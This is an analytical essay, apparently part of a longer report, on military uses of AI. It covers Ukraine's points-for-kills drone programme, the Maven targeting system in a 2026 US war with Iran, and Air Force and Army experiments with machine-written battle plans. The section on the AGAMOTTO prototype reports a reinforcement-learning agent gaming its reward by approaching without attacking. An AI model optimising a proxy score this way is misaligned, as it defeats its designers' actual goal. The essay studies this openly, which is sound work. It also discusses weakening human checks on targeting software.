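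The larger omission is the infantry, who were still outside the programme in January 2026, although the ministry planned to include them later, according to dev.ua's *The Ministry of Defense will expand the "E-points" program*. Ukraine's greatest shortage is of infantry. Some infantry units have set up drone teams to earn points, which may strengthen the units or take men out of the trenches. The published reports do not establish which effect is larger. A soldier called Snake told the BBC that the programme did not solve the basic problem of motivation, since "points won't stop people fleeing from the military".

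Others object to the idea itself. Dymytro called it the product of a "twisted mental habit" of turning everything into profit, including death. When Barker asked Fedorov whether the contest was dehumanising, Fedorov replied that the inhumane thing was starting a full-scale war. That is a fair reply to a Russian critic, but it does not address a Ukrainian soldier's worry about what the contest does to his own side.

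Two US military lawyers, Chad Bird and Michelle Lukomski, take a more favourable view in the Lieber Institute's *Ready Soldier One* (2025). They argue that compulsory video gives investigators a record to check for war crimes, which encourages soldiers to obey the law. But they concede that units might withhold footage of doubtful strikes, or attack on incomplete intelligence to earn points. The first concession weakens their argument considerably, because footage that attackers choose to submit, though good evidence of a hit, is poor evidence that they did nothing wrong elsewhere.

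### Whether the points changed the war

Ukraine's figures for Russian casualties rose after the government raised the points value of a Russian soldier. Officials claimed 18,000 killed or wounded by drones in September 2025, twice as many as in October 2024. They claimed 33,000 for December and over 35,300 killed or seriously wounded for March 2026. According to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine expands 'ePoints' system that rewards battlefield kills with weapons credits* (2026), Fedorov attributes the rise to the higher points and says the decision "paid off".

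These are all official claims. Video makes them harder to invent than Vietnam War body counts, but outsiders cannot check the recordings. Emil Kastehelmi of the Black Bird Group, a Finnish organisation that tracks the war, told the Washington Post that the totals combine dead and wounded, and that some of the wounded may return to fight.

Even accurate totals would not show that the points caused the increase. Russia was sending more infantry forward on foot, and its losses usually rise in autumn and winter, when soldiers have fewer leaves to hide under. More Ukrainian units had also joined the programme and were submitting videos. Some units also receive cash for destroyed equipment, as a battalion commander explained in ArmyInform's *There are rewards in E-Points and monetary ones* (2026). The ministry is best placed to separate these causes. It could compare attacks on soldiers with attacks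 on targets whose value stayed the same, using only units that were in the programme both before and after September 2025 and adjusting for how many of each target were in reach. It has not published such a comparison.

The ministry says it wants to end the war "from a position of strength", and the government's theory of how casualties serve that aim is that Russia will weaken if it loses men faster than it can replace them. American planners in Vietnam also waited for enemy losses to exceed replacements. In 2025 Fedorenko put the necessary losses at 25,000 a month, and in January 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky put the "optimal level" at about 50,000. Fedorov said in May 2026 that for five months in a row Russia had lost more troops than it could mobilise.

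Independent analysts accept part of this. Michael Kofman of the Carnegie Endowment told the Washington Post that Russia could not build up reserves while losing men at that rate and had postponed expanding its army. Franz-Stefan Gady of the Center for a New American Security thought it reasonable to assume that Russia was losing more men than it recruited, but said that it would not run out of men and that its force was not shrinking much. Russia took 4,336 square kilometres in 2025, less than 1% of Ukraine, while the programme was growing. Its advance had clearly slowed by the spring of 2026, according to the Black Bird Group. The slowdown fits the government's theory, but nobody has measured how much of it came from the points.

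Kofman also said that killing infantry would not be enough to win, and that Ukraine needed to regain its advantage in drones and strike further behind the front. In line with this, the government in 2026 raised the reward for finding and killing drone crews and planned a bonus for range. If Kofman is right, the high value placed on infantry in 2025 directed effort at the most urgent threat rather than the one most likely to decide the war, and the government began to correct this within about half a year.

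## The Maven targeting system in the Iran war of 2026

The Maven Smart System, which the American armed forces use, finds many targets itself, suggests weapons for them and transmits the order to strike, whereas Ukraine's points influence pilots who find and choose their own targets. The United States used Maven from the first day of the war that it and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, and on a larger scale than in any earlier American campaign.

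### From detection to strike

Project Maven began in April 2017 as a Pentagon programme to apply AI to drone video, because drones were recording far more than analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the platform Palantir later built.

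Maven combines drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. In 2024 it drew on 179 data sources at Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East. Computer-vision models search the images and draw a yellow box around each possible target. When a user selects a target, an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it. The user can compare these options by distance, fuel and time to strike, but these measures don't show whether the attack would serve the government's aim. The user can then order the attack and watch the result in the same program. According to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, staff used to do all this by moving detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

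The best public evidence of Maven's efficiency comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024. A targeting cell of about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 people that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The exercises compared how much work the two cells could do and how many people they needed, so they do not establish CSIS's further claim that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour or judgement.

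### Language models and the final decision

Computer vision can label a vehicle but cannot interpret what a hundred vehicles are doing, which language models can attempt. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven at the agency that analyses satellite imagery, said that language models can take in thousands of detections, look for patterns over time, and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. At the start of the war, Maven used Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic. The Pentagon was by then in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

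Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 a day with them, according to Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a history of the project, in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). These are the most specific figures on how much the models sped up Maven, but they don't show how many targets the armed forces struck or how many of the 5,000 would pass a careful check.

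Manson told Hendrix (2026), in the interview *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that a commander still makes the final decision to strike and bears responsibility for it. The earlier steps have changed more. Maven's developers counted six points in the decision cycle where a person was involved. By 2023 or 2024, computers were replacing people at three of these points, and people were becoming supervisors at one. American officials often promise that there will always be a "human in the loop", but Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which could mean much less human involvement.

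One Army targeter whom Manson interviewed had been sceptical of the system but came round to it. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little indication of why the software had flagged them. One targeter's account cannot establish how typical this is, but if it is typical, the commander at the end of the chain decides on a case that software has largely assembled and his staff has barely checked.

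### Civilian deaths in Somalia after Maven arrived

American forces installed Maven's first algorithms at an airbase in Somalia in December 2017, after fighting the Islamist group al-Shabaab there for over a decade. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) compared civilian harm before and after that date for Airwars, which records civilian casualties. The counts below come from the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the last row is calculated from them.

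| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and a higher number of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19. The share of harmful strikes rose from about 9 in 64 to 31 or a few more in 153, but chance alone would produce a gap of that size roughly three times in ten.

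Shabibi concludes that nothing in the record supports the advocates' claim that AI reduced harm, though he does not claim that Maven caused the deaths. He notes that the rise in strikes fits Maven's purpose of finding more targets faster. Africa Command, which ran the campaign, disputes many reports of civilian deaths. It says al-Shabaab gains from false claims and has coerced residents into making them.

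### Testing the change in the rules

The obvious alternative explanation is that President Donald Trump loosened the rules for strikes in March 2017, when he reportedly declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The change lowered the threshold for a strike and let lower-ranking officers approve one (Oladipo, 2026, *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*). It also reportedly removed the requirement of near certainty that no civilian would be hurt.

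Strikes increased in the spring of 2017, before Maven arrived, as would be expected if the rules were responsible. According to an AFP report on SpaceWar, Amnesty International counted 34 strikes between the declaration and the end of the year, or about 3.8 a month over nine months. *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2019) reports that Africa Command's total for 2018, the first full year with Maven, was 47, or 3.9 a month. The pace of strikes therefore hardly changed when the software arrived. The two years "before Maven" also include about eight months under the new rules, so the comparison is a poor test of either cause.

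Later presidencies support the same conclusion. American forces carried out 219 strikes in Somalia during Trump's first term, 51 in Joe Biden's four years, and at least 190 in less than a year and a half of Trump's second term, according to The Nation's *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia*. The number of strikes fell by about three-quarters under Biden, even though Maven improved and spread through the armed forces during his term.

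It is also unclear how much the first algorithms contributed. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), drawing on Manson's book, reports that special operators in Somalia at first found them useless and disconnected them. The labels flickered on and off because the program assessed each frame of video separately. Operators later found a use for the algorithms, and in one raid an algorithm spotted a man in the bushes whom every human screener had missed. But more than half of the detections were still wrong, and a program with that error rate could have done a good deal of harm once people began to trust it.

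The 2017 rules explain the number of strikes well, but they explain the higher toll per strike less well. General Thomas Waldhauser, then head of Africa Command, said in April 2017 that he would keep the near-certainty standard even though he no longer needed White House clearance, according to Truthout's *US Counter Terror Air Strikes Double in Trump's First Year*. If he did, the higher toll had another cause or was due to chance. Strikes also became more frequent in early 2019, when Africa Command had already carried out 28, and neither the 2017 rules nor Maven's arrival date explains that by itself. The Pentagon could largely settle the matter by disclosing which strikes used Maven, but it keeps that information classified.

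Maven's role is publicly known in a few cases. During the 2019 raid in Syria that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, it detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men, and a third, a farm labourer named Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said that he and the two men, who were his friends, had been driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim. If his account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but people misjudged why it was there.

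### The course of the war

The opening attack on Iran killed its supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, announced that the United States had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The coalition struck just over 150 in the same period of the 1991 air war against Iraq. Central Command has said that AI cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, though Manson cautions that the first day's total "doesn't have to be because of AI".

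By early April the total had passed 12,000, according to Central Command figures that Manson cited to Hendrix. That is an average of just under 300 targets a day after the first day, or about 315 if the total was 13,000. Both averages are far below the first day's pace and the 5,000 targets a day that Maven could process.

Iran did not collapse. Khamenei's son Mojtaba, whom analysts consider at least as hardline, quickly succeeded him, and the Revolutionary Guards, the force that protects the regime, took over much of the running of the country. Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states and called on allied militias in Lebanon and Iraq. It also closed the Strait of Hormuz, which carries much of the Gulf's oil and had been open when the war began.

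Just Security's *Clausewitz on Operation Epic Fury*, by the international law scholar Michael Schmitt, describes the attempts to end the fighting. In March Iran dismissed an American ceasefire proposal as Washington "negotiating with itself". A truce in April did not settle the status of the strait or the nuclear programme. The two governments signed a memorandum in mid-June, but within about three weeks Iran was attacking merchant ships again. The United States struck back, Trump declared the ceasefire over, and the US Navy blockaded Iran's ports. On 2 August, in the sixth month of a war he had forecast would last four to five weeks, Trump announced another round of strikes.

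### What the government wanted and what it got

The government's aims changed several times. Trump's call for Iranians to "take over your government" suggested that he wanted a new regime, but within days Vice President JD Vance called regime change "incidental" to stopping Iran's nuclear programme. The White House then settled on four objectives, which concerned missiles, the navy, allied militias and nuclear weapons, and later added reopening the strait. The table compares these aims with the situation in early August, using accounts by Schmitt and by Jon Duffy, a retired naval officer writing in the Los Angeles Times.

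| Aim | Position in early August 2026 |
|---|---|
| A new regime (implied at the start) | Khamenei's son rules, and the Revolutionary Guards may be stronger |
| Destroy the missile arsenal | Many launchers gone, but Iran can still hit US bases and Gulf states |
| Destroy the navy | Much of the conventional fleet sunk; fast boats and mines remain |
| End support for allied militias | Iran relies on them more than before |
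| No nuclear weapon (later, an agreement with limits) | Inspectors cannot verify where the enriched uranium is |
| Reopen the strait (added later) | Merchant traffic still severely restricted |

The Pentagon has a good case for claiming military success. American aircraft quickly won control of the sky over Iran and hit thousands of targets with great precision. Even Schmitt, who thinks the war was unlawful and badly conceived, calls the operational achievements impressive. He says the forces were well suited to weakening Iran's armed forces, if that had been the only aim, and that a weaker Iranian navy may have some value to the United States and its partners for years. The Pentagon has a much weaker case for success in the aims that depended on how Iranians would respond.

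Events in the strait were also much like the hypothetical example of a coastal state that attacks shipping. In Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran*, Schmitt explains why American aircraft could not reopen the strait by destroying launchers and boats. Ships stay away because Iran might attack them, and Iran can maintain that threat with a few mines and mobile missiles, which it can replace fairly quickly.

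### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, an American Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Duffy cites an Associated Press reconstruction that found the strike killed at least 157 people, including 123 children. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that UN and Iranian officials put the toll at 168 or more, with over 100 of the dead under 12.

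The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guards naval base. It had once been inside the base, but Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images shows that a wall had separated the two since some time between 2013 and 2016. A preliminary military investigation reportedly found that planners had used outdated targeting data. CNN later reported that senior commanders had bypassed warnings in a database in their hurry to generate targets.

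Based on these reports, the missile probably hit where its planners aimed it, and the planners probably believed, wrongly, that the building was still part of the base. That would make Minab a targeting error rather than a strategy-execution mismatch. The reports do not establish whether Maven put the building on the target list, whether a language model handled the file, or whether the warnings that commanders bypassed appeared in Maven or another system. The investigation's findings were preliminary and became public through the press.

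The two reports imply different roles for the software in the failure. If Maven presented an old entry as current, the fault lies partly with the program and the people who maintained its data, and partly with whoever approved the strike. But if commanders overrode a database warning, the software worked, and the safeguard failed because of the demand for speed. The second possibility fits the worry that faster targeting leaves less time for checking, but it also supports the view that automation could protect civilians. A program that compared each target with recent satellite images might have detected a wall that was at least ten years old.

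### Whether the software made the war worse

Commentators disagree about why so much destruction achieved so few of the government's aims. Steven Feldstein blamed the tools in a November 2026 Newsweek article, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. On this explanation, the systems kept producing targets, and commanders mistook the output for progress.

Some of the evidence is consistent with a separation between tactical action and strategic aims. Central Command published running totals of targets struck, and CNN's report about Minab describes commanders who wanted more targets quickly. Jim Mattis, a former US defence secretary, remarked during the war that targetry is no substitute for strategy. According to Just Security, the early targets had identifiable purposes, but the emphasis later shifted to wearing down Iranian forces in general, and the target list came to include more sites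 that civilians also used. A system that can always supply another target makes such a shift easier.

The daily totals are harder to explain by the supply of targets, because the armed forces struck 300 a day with a system that could process 5,000. Aircraft, crews and munitions were scarcer than targets, and political leaders started and stopped the bombing for their own reasons. The huge number of strikes on the first day also followed a doctrine older than Maven. American air planners prefer to hit as many parts of an enemy's system as possible at once, in the hope of paralysing it. They had done so in 1991, and Maven probably let them do it on a larger scale.

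Striking at that scale may have weakened the United States' bargaining position. Schmitt argues that bombing coerces a government mainly through the damage still to come. The United States killed Khamenei on the first night and hit the most valuable targets early, which used up much of its leverage before any bargaining began and convinced Iran's leaders that they were fighting for survival. American forces at first acted faster than Iran could respond, but they had no follow-on operation ready to exploit the confusion, so the advantage soon faded. A slower targeting system might have left the United States more to bargain with. Still, the choice to kill Khamenei was almost certainly political, and it did not require software that could process thousands of targets.

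Phillips O'Brien, in *AI And War Is Being Oversold Right Now*, takes nearly the opposite view from Feldstein. He thinks AI and autonomous systems will shape future wars, but that early boasts that they were decisive in the bombing of Iran were wrong. If he is right that AI mattered little, it can hardly have undermined the war.

The sources of the strongest claims about Maven support O'Brien's scepticism better than the campaign's failure does, since the failure alone does not prove his point. An unnamed official told Manson that language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision, and most of the other figures come from Palantir or from the headquarters that use its product. None of these sources has published a trial comparing staffs with and without the software under the same conditions. But the exercise in which 20 people did the work of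 2,000 is hard to dismiss altogether. Most plausibly, Maven greatly increased the number of targets a small staff could prepare but had little influence on whether Iran would give in.

### Policy and military performance

Schmitt thinks the fundamental error was to go to war without a clear political objective. He uses Clausewitz's idea of a centre of gravity, the part of an enemy's power on which everything else depends, and which part that is varies with the attacker's aim. To stop Iran from building a nuclear weapon, the United States had to reach the enriched uranium, and nobody could be sure where it was. To change the regime, it had to break a whole system of government, which the death of one man did not do. Because the US government never chose between these aims, its forces spread their strikes across targets that each had some military value but were not decisive for any of these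 aims. Schmitt contrasts this with the strikes of June 2025, when a limited objective suited air power better.

This explanation accounts for more of the record than any other, and it limits what anyone can blame on Maven, since no one could have programmed the system to serve an unsettled aim. But besides the lack of a fixed aim, Schmitt lists assumptions that proved false, including that killing Khamenei would destabilise the regime, that Iran would treat the attack as limited, and that it would leave the strait open. A government with a clear aim could have made the same mistakes. Some of Washington's aims were also clear enough to judge. Nobody there wanted the strait closed, and once reopening it became an objective, more strikes on boats and launchers did not achieve it. From then on, the war does look like a mismatch between tactical action and strategic aims, and people rather than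 software chose to continue.

Duffy objects that critics like Schmitt blame the armed forces too little. He argues that commanders must protect and supply their troops and combine individual missions into a campaign that achieves something, and that they fell short in Iran. An Iranian drone killed six American soldiers in a command post in Kuwait that had no overhead protection. By mid-April, Iranian strikes had damaged or destroyed at least 228 structures and pieces of equipment at 15 American sites. The United States had also used virtually all of two types of long-range Army missile, nearly half of its Tomahawks and 65% of its Patriot interceptors, and it was using them faster than it could replace them.

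Schmitt and Duffy disagree largely about what counts as operational success. Schmitt mostly means that American forces could go where they liked and destroy what they found. Duffy applies the Navy's standard of sea control, the ability to use a stretch of water and deny it to the enemy. By that standard, sinking Iran's conventional fleet was a tactical success in a failed campaign, because those ships were not the main threat to the strait. Duffy's standard is better for an operational headquarters, whose task is to link tactical actions to strategic aims.

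His argument also exposes a gap in the claims for Maven. A system that shortens the time from detection to strike helps a force attack, but it does not put a roof on a command post or build another interceptor. It may even make shortages worse, since a staff that prepares targets faster can use up its missiles sooner, which moves the problem from targeting to supply.

Politicians share responsibility for some of these failures. Commanders had to supply a war that the president had expected to last a few weeks, and Congress and the arms industry determine how quickly new missiles arrive. Duffy acknowledges that outsiders do not know what advice commanders gave in private. According to Just Security, military leaders anticipated that Iran might close the strait, but political leaders rejected the idea.

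## Experiments with machine-written battle plans

Maven can pair a target with a weapon, but a staff still has to plan the supporting tasks, such as which tanker refuels the bomber and who jams the enemy's radar. Since 2025 the US Air Force has tested software for this planning in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The published results show large gains in speed and, for at least one tool, in quality. Their implications for strategy depend on what the judges scored.

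### How the tests worked

The Air Force ran the experiments at an unclassified site in Las Vegas so that companies and allied officers could take part. The officers were mostly air battle managers, who direct aircraft and assign weapons to targets. In the second and third experiments, six teams from industry and one from the military built tools for the officers. According to SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, each experiment took one function from an Air Force model that maps more than 50 decisions in command and control.

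DASH 1, in April 2025, dealt with which actions towards an object, such as attacking or resupplying it, are possible, permissible and desirable. American and Canadian personnel worked through one scenario by hand and then a similar one with the new tools. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports the Air Force's initial findings that staff using the tools made decisions seven times as fast and found three times as many valid solutions, and that the machines made about as many errors as people. But practice on the first scenario may account for part of the gain.

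The next two experiments produced the figures that people quote most often.

| | DASH 2 (July 2025) | DASH 3 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose a weapon for each target | Write a complete course of action |
| Time without software | About 16 minutes for 3 options | About 19 minutes |
| Time with software | About 8 seconds for 10 options | Up to 90% less |
| Valid plans, people | "On par" with the software | 48% |
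| Valid plans, software | 70% in one case | 97% for the best tool |

### Thousands of options and some subtle errors

DASH 2 compared crews with and without software. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*.

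Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team behind the experiment, told reporters that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). The errors were subtle. In an example he gave in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the software chose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud, a mistake that anyone who had not checked the forecast would miss.

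Claude's remarks seem to contradict the official statement that the software was as accurate as people, but both can be true if the human crews also made many mistakes. He blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in checks. The Department of War reported that a single change to one algorithm would have raised its validity from 70% to more than 90%.

Until someone makes such changes, people have to find the errors. If 70% of the 6,000 solutions produced in an hour are valid, 1,800 are not, and an officer who spent one minute on each would need 100 hours to check all 6,000. In practice an officer would read only the few the software ranked highest, so a commander gains little from the other 290 options for each problem.

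### Why the best tool beat the crews

In DASH 3, American, Canadian and British personnel planned an airstrike, rerouted aircraft whose base had been damaged, investigated a strange electromagnetic signal and protected a disabled navy ship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, reports that their plans took about 19 minutes and that 48% were "viable and tactically valid". The machines were up to 90% faster, which would mean just under two minutes. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, said the software needed less than one minute, which would be a saving of about 95%.

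In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, Ohlund gave several reasons for the human crews' high failure rate of 52%. The organisers had deliberately set problems outside the crews' normal training and put the crews under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews also had to absorb about 20 pages of unfamiliar material, including tables of how likely each missile was to destroy its target. They forgot or misremembered some of it, while the software received the same material and retained all of it.

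Planners in a real war would also be stressed and forget things, so the software would probably keep its advantage there. The lack of expertise is less realistic, because a real joint headquarters has specialists in ships and electronic warfare. The 48% came from airmen working outside their field, and a full joint staff might do much better.

The 97% was the score of the best of several tools, and its developers had reorganised every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form the program could use. The Air Force has not published the other tools' scores. Comparing the best tool with a typical crew favours the software, so it would be fairer to compare the best tool with the best crew, or the average tool with a typical crew. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the machine's plans "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point.

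DASH 3 was also a weak test of whether the tools had overcome the weather problem from DASH 2. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so people introduced it by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

### The events of 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three functions in an experiment called MASH. One tool proposed what to do about a target, a second ranked the weapons, and a third added supporting aircraft and other help. Members of the Space Force worked alongside the airmen. Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said that a task had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that with the tool they could do five or six (Henley, 2026, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). His team had also had a week's practice by then, which may explain some of the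 improvement.

The Air Force has not released a validity score for MASH. Ohlund said analysis was still under way but early trends resembled the previous results, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes another two-week event, or possibly the same one, and mentions data on the crews' workload but no score for their plans.

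A validity score would matter more for linked tools than for single ones, because an early mistake can spoil every later step. If three tools were each right 97% of the time, and their errors were independent, all three would be right 91% of the time. The Air Force's model has 13 steps between a problem and an executable plan, and writing courses of action is only one of them. At 97% per step, all 13 would be right about 67% of the time. These figures hold only if nobody corrects errors along the way. By the same reasoning, people who were right 48% of the time would almost never finish a sound plan, yet staffs do, because they catch errors as they go. The speed of linked tools is therefore useful only if it leaves people enough time to catch errors.

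### What "viable and tactically valid" measured

In its published accounts, the Air Force does not define "viable and tactically valid", name the judges or say whether they knew which plans a machine had written. The one concrete error it has described, choosing an infrared weapon for use in cloudy conditions, concerns whether an attack would work. So do the factors Ohlund listed for the machine's plans: risk, fuel, time, the mix of forces and the route.

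Army planners have a broader set of tests. Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*, list four that a course of action should pass:

- It is feasible, meaning that the unit has the time, space and resources to carry it out.
- It is acceptable, meaning that the advantage gained justifies the cost and risk.
- It is suitable, meaning that it can accomplish the mission.
- It is distinguishable, meaning that it differs significantly from the other options.

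"Viable" appears to mean feasible and perhaps also suitable, but suitability is judged only against the mission the staff received. In the strait example, a plan to strike a launcher beside the naval headquarters could be judged viable and tactically valid even if the strike would kill the officers the cabinet wants to spare.

The briefing in DASH 3 included the commander's intent, so the tools had some statement of purpose, and the judges may have taken that intent into account. DASH 1 covered which actions were desirable as well as which were possible, which comes closer to a judgement about aims. But none of the published scores measures whether a plan served a campaign, and an hour of separate problems would have been too short to test that.

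The experiments are therefore good evidence that software can speed up tactical planning, and fairly good evidence that it can reduce errors when the data are clean and the goal is fixed. One would expect this from Goldfarb and Lindsay's distinction between prediction and judgement. The results are not evidence for or against the stronger claim that such software leads to better strategy.

Ohlund's best argument for a strategic benefit is that machines can explore many options and keep them open as a situation develops. With ten sound plans instead of three, a general may find one that avoids the naval headquarters. But Ohlund said that battle managers have no authority to order some of these actions and only prepare the options for a general. The published DASH results cover how well the crews and tools prepared options, not whether a general then chose more wisely. Other experiments, in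 which language models play national leaders, do examine political choices, but those models do not have to handle tactical constraints such as a bomber's fuel.

### What COA-GPT receives and what it is scored on

The companies' tools are secret, but Goecks and Waytowich of the US Army Research Laboratory published the details of COA-GPT, including its instructions. The system uses GPT-4 Turbo, a language model made by OpenAI, and a related model that can also read images.

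The model first receives general instructions and a few short passages of doctrine on forms of attack and defence. The user then supplies a mission, a description of the terrain and a list of every friendly and enemy unit with its position. In the test, the mission was to cross a river by several bridges, destroy all hostile forces and seize an objective called Lion East. Within seconds the model returns a plan with a name, a short explanation and one command for each friendly unit. Each command is either to move to a point and fight whatever the unit meets on the way, or to attack a particular enemy unit.

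The plan then runs in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II, where tanks and infantry replace the game's own units. Sixteen friendly units face 17 enemy ones. The game controls the enemy, which mostly waits in fixed positions at the crossings and fires at anything within range. Each friendly unit keeps to its first command until the battle ends. Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans for each version of the system and ran each plan ten times. They scored the runs as follows:

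score = 10 × (units that cross a bridge + enemy units destroyed − units that retreat over a bridge − friendly units lost)

The formula gives no points for seizing Lion East, the mission's final purpose.

| | Plan 1 | Plan 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Units that cross a bridge | 16 | 8 |
| Enemy units destroyed | 14 | 6 |
| Friendly units lost | 9 | 2 |
| Lion East seized | No | Yes |
| Score | 210 | 120 |

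The formula favours Plan 1, which loses more than half the force and never reaches the objective. This ranking has some justification, because the mission also called for destroying the enemy, and a force that does so can often take the objective afterwards. The score is a reasonable substitute for a measure of mission success in this scenario, but the score alone cannot be used to identify cases where the two differ.

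The text-only version of COA-GPT scored higher on average than earlier programs that had learned the same scenario through thousands of simulated battles. After two rounds of human comments, the best version scored within 3.4% of a human expert. It also lost more friendly units than the expert or the earlier programs. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this is because the others could give new orders throughout the battle, whereas COA-GPT gave each unit one order at the start. The scoring formula partly hides such losses, since one friendly unit lost and one enemy unit destroyed cancel out.

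Goecks and Waytowich also claim that the system follows the commander's intent, citing how the plans changed after the two rounds of comments. The first comment told the model to make both friendly aviation units attack the enemy aviation unit. The second told it which unit should hold one of the bridges and how to divide most of the other units. The example plan changed as instructed, which is useful in a planning tool. But these comments specify what each unit should do, so the experiment shows only that the model could carry out detailed instructions. To test whether it could follow intent, the researchers would have needed to give it only the reason for taking Lion East and then change the situation.

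### A high score without a fight

Corbett (2026), in *AGAMOTTO*, describes a prototype from the US Army Cyber Institute that produces plans in a different way. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulation, at first more or less at random, and gradually favours those that earn more reward. In the test, a squad of about ten soldiers had to destroy an enemy squad of similar size in a digital copy of a training village in California. These were the main rewards:

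| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Enemy squad destroyed | +5 |
| Friendly squad destroyed | −5 |
| One enemy soldier killed | +0.45 |
| One friendly soldier killed | −0.50 |
| A move closer to the enemy | +0.002 |
| A move away from the enemy | −0.0008 |

Corbett trained five versions with slightly different settings. Three of them earned average rewards between 7.75 and 8.66 while killing no enemies and losing no friendly soldiers. They had learned to score well without carrying out the attack. Corbett had removed some of the rewards for casualties from the only version that killed anyone, and it also fell short of success.

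Corbett attributes this to the program settling too early on a course that was better than its near alternatives but not the best available. The reward values may be another reason. A run could last 5,000 steps, so a squad that moved closer at every step would earn 0.002 × 5,000, or 10 points. Killing all ten enemies without loss would earn 5 + 4.5, or 9.5 points, plus whatever the squad had earned on the way, and would end the run. If the program made one decision per step, a long approach earned about as many points as a quick victory and carried no risk.

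This is a small, unfinished prototype, and Corbett reports the failure openly. But it is the clearest case so far of a machine optimizing for the wrong goal, because neither a hurried officer nor vague instructions from a cabinet contributed to the failure. The designer wanted the enemy destroyed and added a small reward for approaching to guide the system towards that goal, but approaching ended up earning more than destroying the enemy. The failure was also easy to see because anyone could count the dead enemies, whereas progress towards a political settlement can't be counted that way.

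COA-GPT needs no training for a new map, while each version of AGAMOTTO trained for two and a half to four hours on a desktop computer. That was within Corbett's six-hour limit but is slow for a small unit. He proposed starting the training from the tactical leader's own plan, but had not yet tested this. Outsiders have few other systems to compare with these. Park, Shim and Kim (2026) note that security rules have kept public evaluations scarce. Their paper, *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, proposes a South Korean design that covers the whole planning process.

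### Plans that hide a choice

Denzel (2026), in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, describes using language models on a real campaign plan as a US Marine Corps planner at the headquarters of US Forces Japan. His team mainly used Anthropic's Claude inside Maven, and also tried OpenAI's models through another service. Denzel reports that the models saved a good deal of time in drafting and revising, but complains that the plans were too tidy.

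A campaign plan has to settle which objectives come first when a force cannot achieve all of them. Denzel found that the models tended to produce balanced plans, with evenly weighted objectives and long lists of tasks. If a staff asked a model for a plan to open the strait, it might get four well-written sections, on destroying launchers, clearing mines, escorting ships and keeping contact with the coastal state's navy. Each section could be sensible, and the reader might not notice that some of the best launcher targets are next to the navy personnel with whom the force needs to keep contact. Someone has to decide whether destroying those launchers matters more than keeping that contact, and the plan makes it easy to put off the decision. Denzel writes that he has seen staffs treat a coherent recommendation from a machine as if it were a decision.

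Denzel acknowledges that staffs wrote evasive plans long before they had language models. But when a coherent plan took weeks to write, the planners had to dwell on the difficult points. A model can now produce one before anybody has argued about priorities. Denzel does not think better data or prompts will solve this, because priorities are a commander's choice rather than facts the software could discover.

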